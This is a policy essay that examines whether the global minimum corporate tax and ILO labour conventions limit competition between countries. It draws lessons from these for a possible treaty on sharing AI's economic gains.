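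There is also evidence that taxes affect investment. Djankov, Shleifer and colleagues compared 85 countries in *The Effect of Corporate Taxes on Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2010). When the effective tax rate was ten percentage points higher, investment tended to be lower by about 2% of GDP, a large difference since investment averaged around a fifth of GDP. Countries with high corporate taxes may differ in other ways that discourage investment, so the true effect could be smaller.

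*In Praise of Tax Havens* (Hong and Smart, 2010) argues that even tax havens can benefit the countries that companies shift profits out of. Suppose a country taxes profits at 25%, and a multinational with a profit of 100 there would leave if it had to pay more than 15. If the company moves 40 of its profit to a haven that charges nothing, it pays 25% of the remaining 60, which is 15, so it stays. The country keeps the jobs and can still tax its less mobile local firms at 25%. A 15% minimum tax on the profit in the haven would add 6 to the company's bill, bringing it to 21. The company would then leave, and the country would lose the 15 it used to collect.

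This argument works when the company has something to move. An AI company that sells subscriptions in a country where it has no staff or data centre can withdraw little except the subscriptions, and it has little reason to do that while its customers there are still profitable after tax. Data centres are more mobile, but the substance carve-out already exempts some of the profit in the countries where they are located. Havens also do harm that Hong and Smart's mechanism leaves out. In *Tax Competition with Parasitic Tax Havens* (2009), Slemrod and Wilson show that havens lead companies to spend money on avoidance and governments to spend it on enforcement, and that they push other countries' tax rates down further. In their model, closing some of the havens makes the remaining countries better off.

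Edwards and Keen address the concern about wasteful governments in *Tax Competition and Leviathan* (1996) by comparing the share of extra revenue that officials would waste with the economic loss a country would suffer if it raised its tax alone. Suppose that loss is 30 cents per dollar raised, mostly because investment moves abroad. If countries raise the tax together, they avoid most of the loss because investment has fewer places to go. Citizens therefore gain from the joint increase if officials waste 20 cents of each extra dollar, but lose if they waste 40. So tax competition may well protect the citizens of a corrupt government and hurt those of a well-run one. A treaty's drafters cannot tell from general theory which kind of government will sign.

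A minimum tax on AI also doesn't require governments to collect more tax in total, because they can use the revenue to cut taxes on wages. If Clausing is right that competition over profits makes governments tax workers instead, then this competition has mainly changed who pays tax rather than limiting the revenue of the wasteful governments that worried Brennan and Buchanan.

### What would change people's minds

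People who trust markets to spread the gains should worry if use grows proportionally faster in the Global North than in the Global South. A rise in the ratio from 1.78 to well above 2, despite falling prices, would be hard to reconcile with their view. They should also reconsider if the leading AI companies earn very large profits while prices keep falling. Users might still be getting most of the value, as Nordhaus's figure implies, but nobody could then dismiss a treaty by saying there was little to share. Supporters of a treaty would have to concede part of their case if competition kept profits thin and poorer countries caught up without one.

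The case for bargains depends heavily on how host countries behave when they are the stronger party. Other countries would have good reason to demand binding rules if a host country cut off a partner's AI services over an unrelated dispute, or if, after several years, only countries with chip factories, minerals or large markets had received deals. Common rules would look much less necessary if the deals brought electricity and usable AI to the poorest countries and survived a change of government in Washington.

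Evidence that a minimum tax moves profits on paper but leaves factories and data centres where they are could persuade defenders of tax competition. If real investment fell instead, supporters of the tax would have to accept a lower rate or a larger carve-out. Neither result would settle the matter for people who mainly object that governments waste money, because they would want to know how governments spent the revenue.

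## Has the global minimum tax stopped countries undercutting each other?

A minimum tax can only restrain competition if governments apply it, and most do not. Of the 218 tax systems that Koch and colleagues could classify, 33 had all three collection rules by 2026 (the domestic top-up tax, the parent-country rule and the backstop rule), 30 had one or two, and 155 had none.

The 155 include the United States, China and India. But counting countries understates the tax's strength, because the parent-country rule also covers subsidiaries in places that have adopted none of the rules.

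| Tax systems with each rule | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | 35 | 54 | 62 |
| Parent-country rule | 32 | 46 | 47 |
| Backstop rule | 0 | 31 | 33 |

Most of the places that have fully adopted the minimum tax are in Europe. Of the 33 places with the backstop rule, 26 are European. EU law requires member states to apply both the parent-country and the backstop rules, though members with few multinational headquarters may wait. Six African countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, have a domestic top-up tax, but none of them has the backstop.

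The domestic top-up tax has spread furthest because it has few drawbacks for the governments that adopt it. It brings in money that another country might otherwise collect, and the ordinary tax rate can stay low. By contrast, the parent-country rule raises the tax on a country's own multinationals. The backstop may drive away foreign multinationals, since a group with most of its operations in a single backstop country could move some of them out to avoid being taxed there on profits it earned elsewhere.

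The pattern of adoption supports Devereux's prediction that adoption by headquarters countries would lead others to adopt, though the evidence is correlational. Koch and colleagues found that a headline rate one percentage point lower went with a 1.2-point higher chance of having a domestic top-up tax. That chance was also about 7.7 points higher for each additional country with the parent-country rule among the ten that invest most in a given country. The backstop showed no similar association. Of the 22 places that the study classes as tax havens, 14 now have the domestic tax. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands are among those that still have none of the rules.

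### Headline tax rates since 2015

Average corporate tax rates fell until about 2021 and have risen slightly since.

| Average headline rate | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 31.52% | 26.99% | 29.06% |
| OECD members | 24.72% | 23.33% | 24.15% |
| Other countries | 22.90% | 21.99% | 22.12% |
| Tax havens | 13.49% | 13.27% | 14.62% |

Bermuda raised its rate from 0% to 15% and the United Arab Emirates from 0% to 9%, and together they account for about four-fifths of the rise in the havens' average. Bermuda's new tax applies only to groups large enough to fall under the minimum tax, so the rate for everyone else there is still 0%.

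Larger low-tax countries have mostly kept their rates unchanged. Ireland still charges 12.5%, Qatar and Bulgaria 10%, and Hungary 9%, all with a domestic top-up tax for large groups. Among the 33 places with rates below 15% in 2021, the average rate rose from 3.35% to 5.97% in economies smaller than $10 billion, but only from 8.50% to 9.06% in larger ones.

So far, the higher-tax countries that seemed most likely to lower their rates towards 15% have mostly not done so, contrary to what critics of floors had predicted. Of the 67 places that charged between 15% and 25% in 2021, 13 had raised their rate by 2025 and only 3 had cut it. Countries above 25% made 19 cuts and 5 increases, but their average rate fell by less than half a point and remains above 28%.

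It is harder to say how much of this the minimum tax caused. Governments also had pandemic debts to pay, as Koch and colleagues point out. The timing doesn't match perfectly either. According to OECD statistics reported in Andersen's *2026 OECD Corporate Tax Update* (2026), the average rate across the countries in the tax talks has been stable at around 21.2% since 2020, the year before the agreement. The minimum tax may have helped keep the decline from resuming, even if it did not stop it.

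Headline rates can also be misleading. Malta has charged 35% throughout the period, but shareholders can reclaim up to six-sevenths of the tax, which leaves as little as 5%. In September 2025 Malta responded to the minimum tax by letting companies choose a final tax of 15% with no refund, which left the headline rate unchanged.

### What companies did in the first year

The best evidence on company behaviour comes from an OECD working paper, *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza, 2026). It compares groups just above the €750 million revenue threshold, which have to comply with the minimum tax, with groups just below it, which do not but are otherwise likely to be similar. The paper looks at how each kind of group changed between 2022–2023, before the tax, and 2024, its first year.

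Suppose the effective tax rate of groups just above the threshold rose from 20% to 22%, while the rate of groups just below it rose from 20% to 20.5%. The half-point rise common to both might come from inflation or a change in ordinary tax law. The extra 1.5 points would be the estimated effect of the minimum tax. This estimate is valid only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the minimum tax.

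Tax rates rose by an estimated one to two percentage points, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). They also rose for groups that had paid low rates before the reform, so the tax seems to have reached at least some of its intended targets. The OECD found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment.

That is encouraging, but it does not show whether countries still lure investment away from one another. The study measures each group's total investment and jobs, so it would record no effect if a company cancelled a data centre in Germany and built the same one in Singapore. The groups near the threshold are also far smaller than the leading AI companies, which have more subsidiaries and more to gain from moving profits between them. The backstop was not yet in force anywhere in 2024.

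In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026), the Cato Institute's director of tax policy studies, predicts that investment will eventually fall by about 8%. He reaches this figure by applying recent research on how investment responds to tax to the paper's estimate of a 1.7-point rise in effective rates. The 85-country comparison by Djankov, Shleifer and colleagues implies a much smaller fall of about 1.7%, since a rate ten points higher went with roughly a tenth less investment in their data. The two calculations measure tax rates differently, so this is only a rough check. Michel also accepts that the carve-out shifts most of the burden onto intangible assets, which makes a fall as large as 8% less likely while the carve-out lasts. He is right that one year is too short to rule out a decline.

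Michel also argues from the same paper that governments could have taxed their own multinationals without an international agreement, because effective rates rose most for groups whose home country applies the parent-country rule. Some could have, and the United States began taxing its companies' foreign profits on its own in 2017. But most governments had not done so before the agreement, as one would expect if each feared putting its own companies at a disadvantage. The finding that this rule raised tax rates in 2024 does not show that governments would have adopted it separately.

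### Why revenue fell short of the forecast

The OECD estimates that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts. It based this estimate on the change in effective rates, not on the money tax offices received. In January 2024, it had projected $155 billion to $192 billion a year, or 6.5% to 8.1% (OECD, 2024).

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the tax was only starting in 2024. Thomas, reporting the results for Reuters, attributes the gap to the study covering a single year, whereas the projection described what the tax could eventually raise. Fewer than 40 governments had a domestic top-up tax that year. A third of the projected revenue was supposed to come from companies shifting less profit, and companies may need several years to unwind the structures they use to shift it. The US exemption did not contribute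 to the gap, since it started only in 2026.

The slow start explains only part of the shortfall, because the OECD has also lowered its forecast of what the tax will eventually raise, to between 3.2% and 5.4% of receipts, or $91 billion to $155 billion a year. Comparing midpoints, first-year revenue was 4.4 percentage points below the 2024 projection, and the new forecast is 3 points below it. By that measure, the slow start explains about a third of the first-year gap. Its real share is probably larger, since the new forecast also allows for the US exemption and other concessions that governments made after 2024.

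Michel blames the forecasts. In 2023 the OECD estimated that the minimum tax would raise 9% of receipts, and it lowered that estimate in 2024. He says the forecasters assumed that nearly every country would adopt the tax, ignored compromises that were bound to happen, and relied on old data that overstated profit shifting. The Tax Foundation, an American research group that is often sceptical of the project, suspects double counting. Data from around 2018 still include profits in complicated Irish arrangements that companies later had to phase out. If earlier reforms had already brought those profits back into tax, a forecast based on the old data would count the same revenue again as a gain from the minimum tax.

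Supporters of a stronger tax blame loopholes. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group that favours higher taxes on multinationals, estimated that a 15% minimum could have raised about $270 billion in 2023, but that exemptions and other concessions cut this to about $136 billion (Fortune, 2023). The lower figure is much closer to what the OECD now finds.

Closing the concessions would raise a lot if they account for the low revenue, but little if profit shifting had already declined and left less to collect. The first-year figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both may well be true.

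The OECD (2026) also expects the differences between countries' effective rates to shrink by 19% to 25% once the tax has had its full effect. After a reduction of that size, a company that had saved 12 cents in tax on each dollar of profit by earning it in one country instead of another would still save 9 or 10 cents. In the OECD's model, profit shifting falls by more, between 22.6% and 44.6%, but more than half of it remains.

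### From low rates to credits and grants

Governments that want to attract companies now have to consider how the minimum tax treats each kind of incentive. The government pays a **refundable tax credit** in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it. If the cash arrives within a set period, the credit counts as income and causes a much smaller top-up than an ordinary credit, which counts as a cut in tax.

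Koch and colleagues list eight countries that have introduced or redesigned credits to get the better treatment: Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore. Singapore, which used to rely heavily on reduced rates for favoured activities, has restructured several of its incentives as refundable credits and promised further changes in its 2026 budget. Bermuda introduced credits alongside its new 15% tax, including one for multinational insurers that depends on their local staff and spending. A company there may face a much higher headline rate than before but get part of the tax back.

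Many countries still offer a reduced tax rate on income from patents, and across 32 tax systems those rates barely changed between 2020 and 2024. The reduced rates are now worth less to large multinationals, because a top-up tax can recover the saving, but smaller companies still benefit in full.

The rules treat cash grants much like refundable credits, and some incentives don't enter the calculation. A government can lower the income tax on a company's foreign engineers or waive sales tax on its servers without affecting the company's effective tax rate on profit. Policy discussions in China have included moving incentives into taxes outside the minimum, such as value-added tax.

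Poorer countries are at a disadvantage in this kind of competition. A tax holiday, under which a new investor pays no profit tax for several years, requires no cash from the government and is easy to run. But if the investor is a large multinational, the minimum tax can now take away most of the benefit, so Vietnam has been looking for alternatives to its existing tax breaks. A refundable credit keeps more of its value, but the government has to pay it even when the company has made no profit. Malawi probably cannot afford to replace a tax holiday with such payments, although Germany can.

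### The incentive safe harbour

In January 2026 governments agreed to treat some tax incentives more generously under a rule called the substance-based tax incentive safe harbour. It applies to financial years from 2026 onwards, once a country has enacted it. If an incentive qualifies, the company can add its value back to the tax it has paid when calculating its effective rate. The incentive then causes no top-up tax, and the government no longer has to design it as a cash payment.

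Suppose a company earns 100 and owes 15 in tax, and the government gives it a credit of 4. The table leaves out the substance carve-out for simplicity.

| | Credit counted as a tax cut | Credit counted as income | Credit under the safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit in the calculation | 100 | 104 | 100 |
| Tax in the calculation | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Effective rate | 11% | 14.4% | 15% |
| Top-up tax | 4 | 0.60 | 0 |
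| What the company keeps of the credit | 0 | 3.40 | 4 |

Under the safe harbour, the company pays 11, but the calculation adds back the 4 and treats the company as having paid 15. This is why Bloomberg Tax's *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses* describes the new category as better for companies than a refundable credit. A company can also move part of a refundable credit into the new category if that saves it money.

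Only some tax breaks qualify, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes two kinds that do. One depends on what the company spends, for example on research, staff or equipment, and cannot exceed the actual cost. The other depends on how many units of a physical product the company makes in the country. Electricity generation counts as physical production, so a credit for each megawatt-hour from a power plant beside a data centre could qualify, but a credit for each million tokens the data centre processes presumably could not.

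The protected incentives are also capped in each country at 5.5% of the company's payroll or 5.5% of the yearly depreciation on its physical assets, whichever is larger. Alternatively, the company can commit for five years to a cap of 1% of the assets' book value.

For a software company with a payroll of 20 and no equipment, the cap is 1.1, so it could protect only that much of the credit of 4. If the rest counted as a tax cut, the top-up would take back 2.9. For an AI company with the same payroll and servers worth 400 that lose 80 of their value in a year, the cap is 4.4, which covers the whole credit. The 1% alternative would give it a cap of only 4. That option suits buildings better, because they lose value slowly.

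The same servers reduce the tax twice, through the substance carve-out and through the incentives allowed under the cap. At 2026 rates, the carve-out exempts about 31.5 of the AI company's profit of 100 from the top-up tax. If the country charged no ordinary profit tax, the top-up would be 15% of the remaining 68.5, or about 10.3. With the full 4.4 of protected incentives, the lowest possible tax falls to about 7.3. For a company with this many servers, the floor is about half the advertised 15%.

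PwC nevertheless calls the safe harbour "neither particularly generous nor especially straightforward", and it would do little for a company with few staff and little equipment. PwC also expects the benefits to go mainly to countries with high payroll costs and substantial assets. A thousand engineers paid $150,000 a year would give a cap of $8.25 million, while a thousand paid $15,000 would give a cap of only $825,000. At those salaries, a poor country would get a tenth as much protection for employing the same number of people, although it can offer protection for equipment on equal terms.

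### How companies arrange themselves around the rules

Companies can respond by changing their structure as well as by asking for better incentives, though there is little direct evidence of this yet. Koch and colleagues note that American investment in Singapore grew by 77% between 2020 and 2024, and suggest that companies may prefer places with incentives that fit the new rules. But Singapore's domestic top-up tax began only in 2025, so the growth may have had other causes.

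Chinese multinationals show more clearly how much a company's structure matters. Tencent, Alibaba and Xiaomi all have their top holding company in the Cayman Islands, which applies none of the rules. The five places that receive the most Chinese foreign investment, together more than 70% of the total, have no backstop. Subsidiaries in Hong Kong or Europe could still expose these groups to top-up tax, yet Tencent, Alibaba and the bank ICBC told shareholders they expected no material effect. The carmaker BYD set aside about €1.2 million, or roughly 0.02% of its profit.

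This has explanations besides successful avoidance. Chinese companies set up many of these holding structures to raise money from foreign investors, and some may owe little top-up tax because they already pay enough tax. In their latest accounts, Alibaba's tax was about 23% of its profit and Tencent's was about 19%. These are worldwide averages, so either company could still have a lightly taxed subsidiary.

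The incentives to restructure will probably grow. A group still subject to the backstop has a reason to keep its staff and assets out of the countries that apply it. Doing so can make the group more complicated and less efficient, so it is worthwhile only if the tax saving is large enough.

### Competition for data centres

AI companies spend heavily on data centres, and governments compete hard to attract them. Data centres made up more than a fifth of the value of the world's greenfield investment projects in 2025, with over $270 billion announced, according to UN figures in the Indian Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026).

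India's offer is unusually long. The 2026 budget proposed that foreign cloud companies pay no Indian tax on income from serving customers worldwide through data centres in India. The exemption covers the tax years from 2026–27 to 2046–47, and the Finance Act 2026 put it into law, as International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus* confirms. It comes with four main conditions:

- The government must name the foreign company as eligible.
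- The foreign company must buy its data-centre services from an Indian company, and cannot own or operate the facility itself.
- The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology must approve the data centre.
- Sales to customers in India must go through an Indian reseller.

In August 2026 the government introduced a bill to drop the separate approvals for companies and data centres. The industry association Nasscom welcomed it because eligibility would depend on meeting the conditions in the law rather than being named in an official notice, according to IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026).

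The Indian data-centre company and the reseller still pay ordinary Indian tax on their profits. If the data centre belongs to the same group as the foreign company, tax officials will accept a profit of 15% on its costs without a detailed check.

For example, an Indian data-centre company might spend $100 million a year running AI models for its foreign sister company. It would report a profit of $15 million and pay $3.75 million in tax at an illustrative rate of 25%. If the foreign company made a $200 million profit selling those services outside India, India would collect no tax on that profit.

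India may be giving up less than this suggests, because a foreign company that merely rents computing from an Indian firm might not owe Indian tax even without the exemption. Taxsutra (2026) explains that the provision is meant to settle that doubt. Twenty years of certainty could still be worth a good deal to a company deciding where to spend billions of dollars, even if a court would have ruled that it owed no tax.

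The global minimum tax seems unlikely to undo the offer. India has none of the three collection rules, so it charges no top-up tax itself. Other countries could charge one if the group's effective rate in India were below 15%, but that rate would normally include only the profits that belong to the group's Indian operations. In the example, those profits are the data-centre company's $15 million, taxed at 25%. The exempt $200 million belongs to a company elsewhere and would usually count towards the rate in that company's country. If that company is in Ireland, Ireland's domestic top-up tax applies. If it is in the Cayman Islands and has an American parent, the profit may escape the minimum tax and face only the United States' own tax on foreign earnings.

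Indian states compete as well. India Briefing's *Gujarat Launches Data Center Policy 2026-2029 to Attract Hyperscale Investments* (2026) reports that Gujarat offers incentives lasting 20 years, including capital subsidies and measures on electricity prices. In the United States, a presidential order from July 2025 provides for faster permits, the use of federal land, loans, grants and tax incentives for large data centres.

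A minimum tax hardly restricts this kind of support. Suppose a data-centre company earns 100 and pays 25 in tax, and the government gives it a tax-free grant. Because the grant counts as income, the effective rate is 25 divided by the sum of 100 and the grant. A grant of 66, more than twice the tax collected, would still leave that rate just above 15%. Cheap land and electricity would affect the calculation only by raising profits. To limit competition for data centres, a treaty would have to subtract subsidies from the tax a company pays, and governments would have to agree on how to value a discounted power supply or a plot of public land.

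## Do countries keep labour standards that carry no penalty?

A country that undertaxes a multinational can lose the revenue to another government under the global minimum tax. Most labour treaties carry no such penalty. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, has written minimum standards since 1919. It relies mainly on reports, expert criticism and embarrassment to get countries to meet them. A treaty on AI gains could easily end up relying on similar methods, since reluctant governments find them the easiest to accept.

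### How a labour convention works

The ILO adopts its treaties, called conventions, at a conference in Geneva each June. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and a convention needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. Every government, even one that voted against the convention, must then put it before whoever can turn it into national law, usually parliament. Governments do not have to recommend ratification, and a country that never ratifies a convention is not bound by it.

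A country that ratifies an ILO convention must bring its law and practice into line with it and report regularly on how it has done so. Unions and employers' organisations can send in their own submissions. A committee of 20 independent lawyers reads the reports and submissions and writes to governments about gaps. According to the committee's latest annual report in Arabic, *تقرير لجنة الخبراء بشأن تطبيق الاتفاقيات والتوصيات* (2026), the committee received 1,340 government reports, or 73.7% of those it had requested, so about 480 were missing. It also received 856 submissions from unions and employers, issued 1,658 comments, and recorded its satisfaction with progress in 25 cases across 24 countries.

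Those 25 cases are few enough to suggest that the committee's letters seldom produce quick results. They are not a success rate, though, because many comments only ask for information and a government may need years to change a law. The employers' group at the conference takes the number of comments as evidence of widespread non-compliance, and blames governments that ratified without checking whether they could keep their promises.

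The committee's views are not binding. A second committee, made up of governments, employers and workers, selects some of the cases for public discussion at the conference, where it can ask for more information or propose that the government accept a visit from ILO advisers. A diplomat may well find it unpleasant to explain to foreign ministers and unions why a union leader is in jail, but the government can still choose to do nothing.

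The ILO is trying to make reporting less of a burden. From 2027 governments will report by theme, with one report covering all the conventions they have ratified on wages, for example. They will report every three, four or six years depending on the subject, according to the ILO's *The Future of Reporting* (2026). The ILO suspended regular reports for 2026 to prepare for the change, but still asked for first reports on new ratifications and reports on some urgent cases.

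### Complaints and Article 33

Unions and employers' organisations can also formally allege that a country is breaking a convention it has ratified. Any conference delegate, or another country that has ratified the same convention, can file a complaint, and the ILO may then appoint a commission of inquiry. If the government ignores the commission's recommendations, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the governing body (the ILO's executive council) recommend to the conference whatever action it considers "wise and expedient" to secure compliance.

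The conference has used Article 33 only three times. The first two were against Myanmar in 2000, over forced labour, and Belarus in 2023, over the suppression of independent unions, according to Just Style, a clothing-industry news site. The third was against Myanmar again, in June 2025. In the Belarus resolution, the conference demanded that the government carry out recommendations that a commission of inquiry had made 18 years earlier, according to Scoop's *This Year's International Labour Conference (ILC) At The ILO Issued A Stark* (2023).

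Even when it invokes Article 33 of its constitution, the ILO cannot impose sanctions itself. It can only ask governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with the country concerned. China, Russia, Belarus and Laos objected to the 2025 resolution on Myanmar (US-ASEAN Business Council, *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar*, 2025). Myanmar's labour ministry replied that the decision would not affect employers, workers or businesses there (Bernama, *Myanmar Junta Rejects UN Labour Resolution as Politically Driven*, 2025).

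The earlier Myanmar case went better, at least for a while. After the 2000 resolution, the government let the ILO station an official in the country and later agreed to a complaints procedure for victims of forced labour. The ILO lifted its last restrictions in 2013. But by then Myanmar had also faced years of Western sanctions and begun a political opening, so it is hard to say how much the ILO contributed. The military took power again in 2021.

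### A dispute over what the standard is

Without a court, it is also hard to settle disagreements about what the parties have promised. Convention No. 87, from 1948, protects the right to form unions but does not mention strikes. The experts had long interpreted it to include a right to strike, and employers had long objected. In November 2023 the ILO's governing body referred the question to the International Court of Justice. This was only the second time a dispute over the meaning of an ILO convention had been sent to an international court.

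In May 2026 the International Court of Justice decided by ten votes to four that ILO Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The judges reasoned that striking can fall within the ordinary meaning of the "activities" that unions have a right to organise. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) explains that the opinion is advisory and leaves the scope and conditions of the right open. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but says it probably won't end the argument.

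While the case was pending, the employers' group wanted the experts to stop commenting on strikes. A government accused of breaking the rule could point out that the ILO's members did not agree that the rule existed. AI gains are much harder to define than strikes, so a treaty on them would need someone with the authority to settle such disputes, preferably without decades of delay.

### One convention, several levels

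ILO conventions often let poorer countries start with a lower standard. The Minimum Age Convention of 1973 generally sets the minimum working age at 15, but a country with a less developed economy and school system may start at 14. The requirement is still measurable, and a government that chooses the lower age has to explain in its reports why it still needs the exception.

The Social Security Convention of 1952 is more flexible. It covers nine kinds of benefit, including pensions, medical care and unemployment pay, and a country can ratify it by accepting only three, including at least one from a list of five. For a standard beneficiary, the minimum unemployment pay is 45% of the previous wage, normally for at least 13 weeks. If an AI treaty promised displaced workers 60% for six months, someone who used to earn $1,000 a month would get $3,600 over that period, against about $1,350 under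 the 1952 minimum. But a country can ratify the convention without accepting unemployment pay at all. An AI treaty that let countries choose benefits in the same way would probably attract more of them, but some would leave out the benefit that mattered most.

In June 2026 the ILO adopted a convention on work arranged through digital platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps. Convention No. 193 is the ILO's first to include rights on automated management. A platform must tell workers how it uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about their work. A worker who loses an account to an automated decision can ask for a written explanation and a review, with "appropriate human involvement".

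The convention covers some of the people who help build AI, because it applies to online work such as labelling data and moderating content (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). Much of this work is done in user countries, so a wage floor for it would be one of the more direct ways to give them a share of AI's gains.

The wage floor has a large gap, though. Suppose a platform pays a data labeller $10 for an eight-hour day in a country where the minimum wage is $1.50 an hour. If she is an employee, the government must ensure she gets at least $12. If she is genuinely self-employed, it only has to "give consideration" to extending the minimum wage to her. In a country with no minimum wage, the convention does not require any particular pay for anyone.

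The convention does try to stop companies from labelling employees as self-employed. Governments must take "appropriate measures" to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they work and are paid. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads this as requiring measures that work in practice, and thinks a person who can reverse the decision must carry out the promised review. He is a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the talks. A government that wants to do less could read the same words more narrowly. The ILO also did not finish the more detailed guidance that was supposed to accompany the convention.

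The vote on the convention was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The US and New Zealand governments voted against it, and 11 other governments abstained, including those of Germany, the United Kingdom and India, according to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the social and solidarity economy. Voting in favour commits a government to very little. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, notes that the convention will enter into force after two countries ratify it and will bind only countries that have ratified it. BWI's *Mauritius* (2026) reports that by September unions in Mauritius were pressing their labour minister to ratify it.

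### What ratification changes

Universal ratification of a labour standard has not ended child labour. In August 2020, Convention No. 182, against the worst forms of child labour, became the first ILO convention ratified by every member. It prohibits slavery, sexual exploitation and hazardous work for anyone under 18. Yet the ILO and UNICEF estimated in 2025 that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, including 54 million in hazardous work.

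| Year | Children in child labour | Of which in hazardous work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 246 million | 171 million |
| 2020 | 160 million | 79 million |
| 2024 | 138 million | 54 million |

Hazardous work has therefore fallen by more than two-thirds since about the time the convention was adopted. This decline matters, but it can't all be credited to the convention, because incomes rose and many more children went to school over the same period. Universal ratification makes the convention's effect harder to isolate, since there are no countries outside it to compare with. The statistics also don't measure legal compliance exactly, because each government decides, within limits, which jobs count as hazardous under its own law.

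Even when some countries have ratified a convention and others have not, comparing them can mislead. If 10% of children work in the countries that ratified and 20% in those that did not, ratification seems to halve child labour. But if the figures were 12% and 22% before anyone ratified, child labour fell by two points in both groups, and the convention may have had no effect. Comparing changes instead of levels helps, but a government might ratify because it is already building schools, and child labour would then have fallen anyway. Another might ratify to deflect criticism of worsening conditions, which would make the convention look harmful.

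Ratification can be a poor guide to a country's starting point. The United States has ratified 14 ILO conventions, far fewer than most rich countries, partly because it is reluctant to ratify any that would require changes to its domestic law. A government with little intention of enforcing a convention has less reason to hesitate before ratifying it.

Research has not found that ratifying labour conventions has much effect on average. In *The International Labor Organization and the Welfare State* (1993), Strang and Chang found that ratifying social security conventions was associated with higher welfare spending in industrialised countries between 1960 and 1980, but not in poorer ones. In *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* (2017), Peksen and Blanton found that countries that ratified tended to have weaker labour rights in practice, even after they tried to adjust for which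 countries choose to ratify. They suspect that governments can use ratification as cover for poor practices, which seems plausible for some governments. But such statistical adjustments depend on strong assumptions, and it would be rash to conclude that ratifying a labour treaty usually hurts workers.

In *The impact of minimum age of employment regulation on child labor and schooling* (2012), Edmonds and Shrestha tested whether national minimum-age laws change what people do. If a country enforces a minimum age of 15, the share of children in paid work should jump at 15. They looked for such a jump in household surveys from 59 mostly low-income countries and found no evidence that any of them enforced its minimum age, though one appeared to enforce its rules on light work. Age explained less than 1% of the variation in whether children had paid work, while differences between households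 explained 63%. Comparing children just below and just above the minimum age in the same country avoids much of the trouble with comparing countries, because those children live under the same government.

The study does not rule out slower effects. A convention might lead a government to fund schools or pay poor families to keep children at home, which would reduce child labour at every age without causing a jump at 15. But the study is fairly strong evidence against the idea that writing an international minimum into national law will by itself change what employers do.

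### Do countries undercut each other on labour standards?

Weak enforcement might result from poverty or neglect, or it might be deliberate, if governments relax their standards to compete for companies with countries that have relaxed theirs. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards*, tested for such competition using data on 135 countries over 17 years. They used spatial estimation, which typically works with a weighted average of other countries' scores, to estimate how far a country's labour standards move with those of other countries.

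If the coefficient on the other countries' average is 0.4, for example, a country's own score falls by four points when that average falls by ten. Because the country also influences the others, the researcher has to separate the two effects.

Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries tend to cut labour standards when other countries do, and that this link is stronger for labour practices than for labour laws. This makes sense because a government can please investors by sending out fewer inspectors, while keeping the ILO and the unions happy by leaving its labour code unchanged. An earlier version of the study, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), covered 148 developing countries over 18 years and found that competition was strongest where standards were already low.

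The finding is not conclusive. If unions lost strength everywhere at once, standards in many countries would fall together even if no government were reacting to another. A positive coefficient is also equally consistent with countries raising each other's standards. In that case, a floor that forced the lowest countries to improve would lead others to improve as well, much as tax rates do in Hebous and Keen's model.

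Other studies suggest that the result depends on what countries are competing for. Olney's *A race to the bottom? Employment protection and foreign direct investment* (2013) found that OECD countries loosened their rules on dismissing workers in response to one another, so rich countries may compete through written law too. By contrast, *Trade-based diffusion of labor rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) found that among 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002, those that exported to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves. The association was weaker for labour practices.

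Together, these studies support a limited version of the race to the bottom. Some governments seem to respond to each other's labour standards, but not always by lowering their own, and the written law can be a poor guide to what happens in practice. A treaty body that mostly reads laws would miss a good deal of this. The unions' submissions to the ILO are valuable partly because a union can report that an inspector never came.

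### Ships that cannot stay outside the rules

The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 is enforced differently. It sets minimum standards for seafarers' pay, rest, food, accommodation and medical care. For instance, a country must either limit work to 14 hours in any 24-hour period or guarantee at least ten hours of rest in that period. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, is responsible for certifying that the ship complies.

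On its own, that would encourage countries to compete for ships by lowering their standards, because an owner can register a ship almost anywhere. The convention lets countries that have ratified it inspect foreign ships in their ports, and Article V requires that ships from countries that have not ratified receive no "more favourable treatment" than ships from countries that have. If an inspector finds a serious or repeated breach, or conditions that endanger the crew, the ship may not leave until the owner has fixed the problem or agreed a plan to fix it.

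Suppose an owner saves $150,000 a year by overworking and underpaying the crew of a ship that earns $20,000 a day. One week in detention costs $140,000, nearly the whole saving, and the owner still has to pay the crew what they are owed. Registering the ship in a country that has not ratified the convention does not help, and may make matters worse, because a ship without the convention's certificate can expect a closer inspection. If port inspections covered only ships from ratifying countries, owners would have a reason to register elsewhere and governments would have a reason not to ratify.

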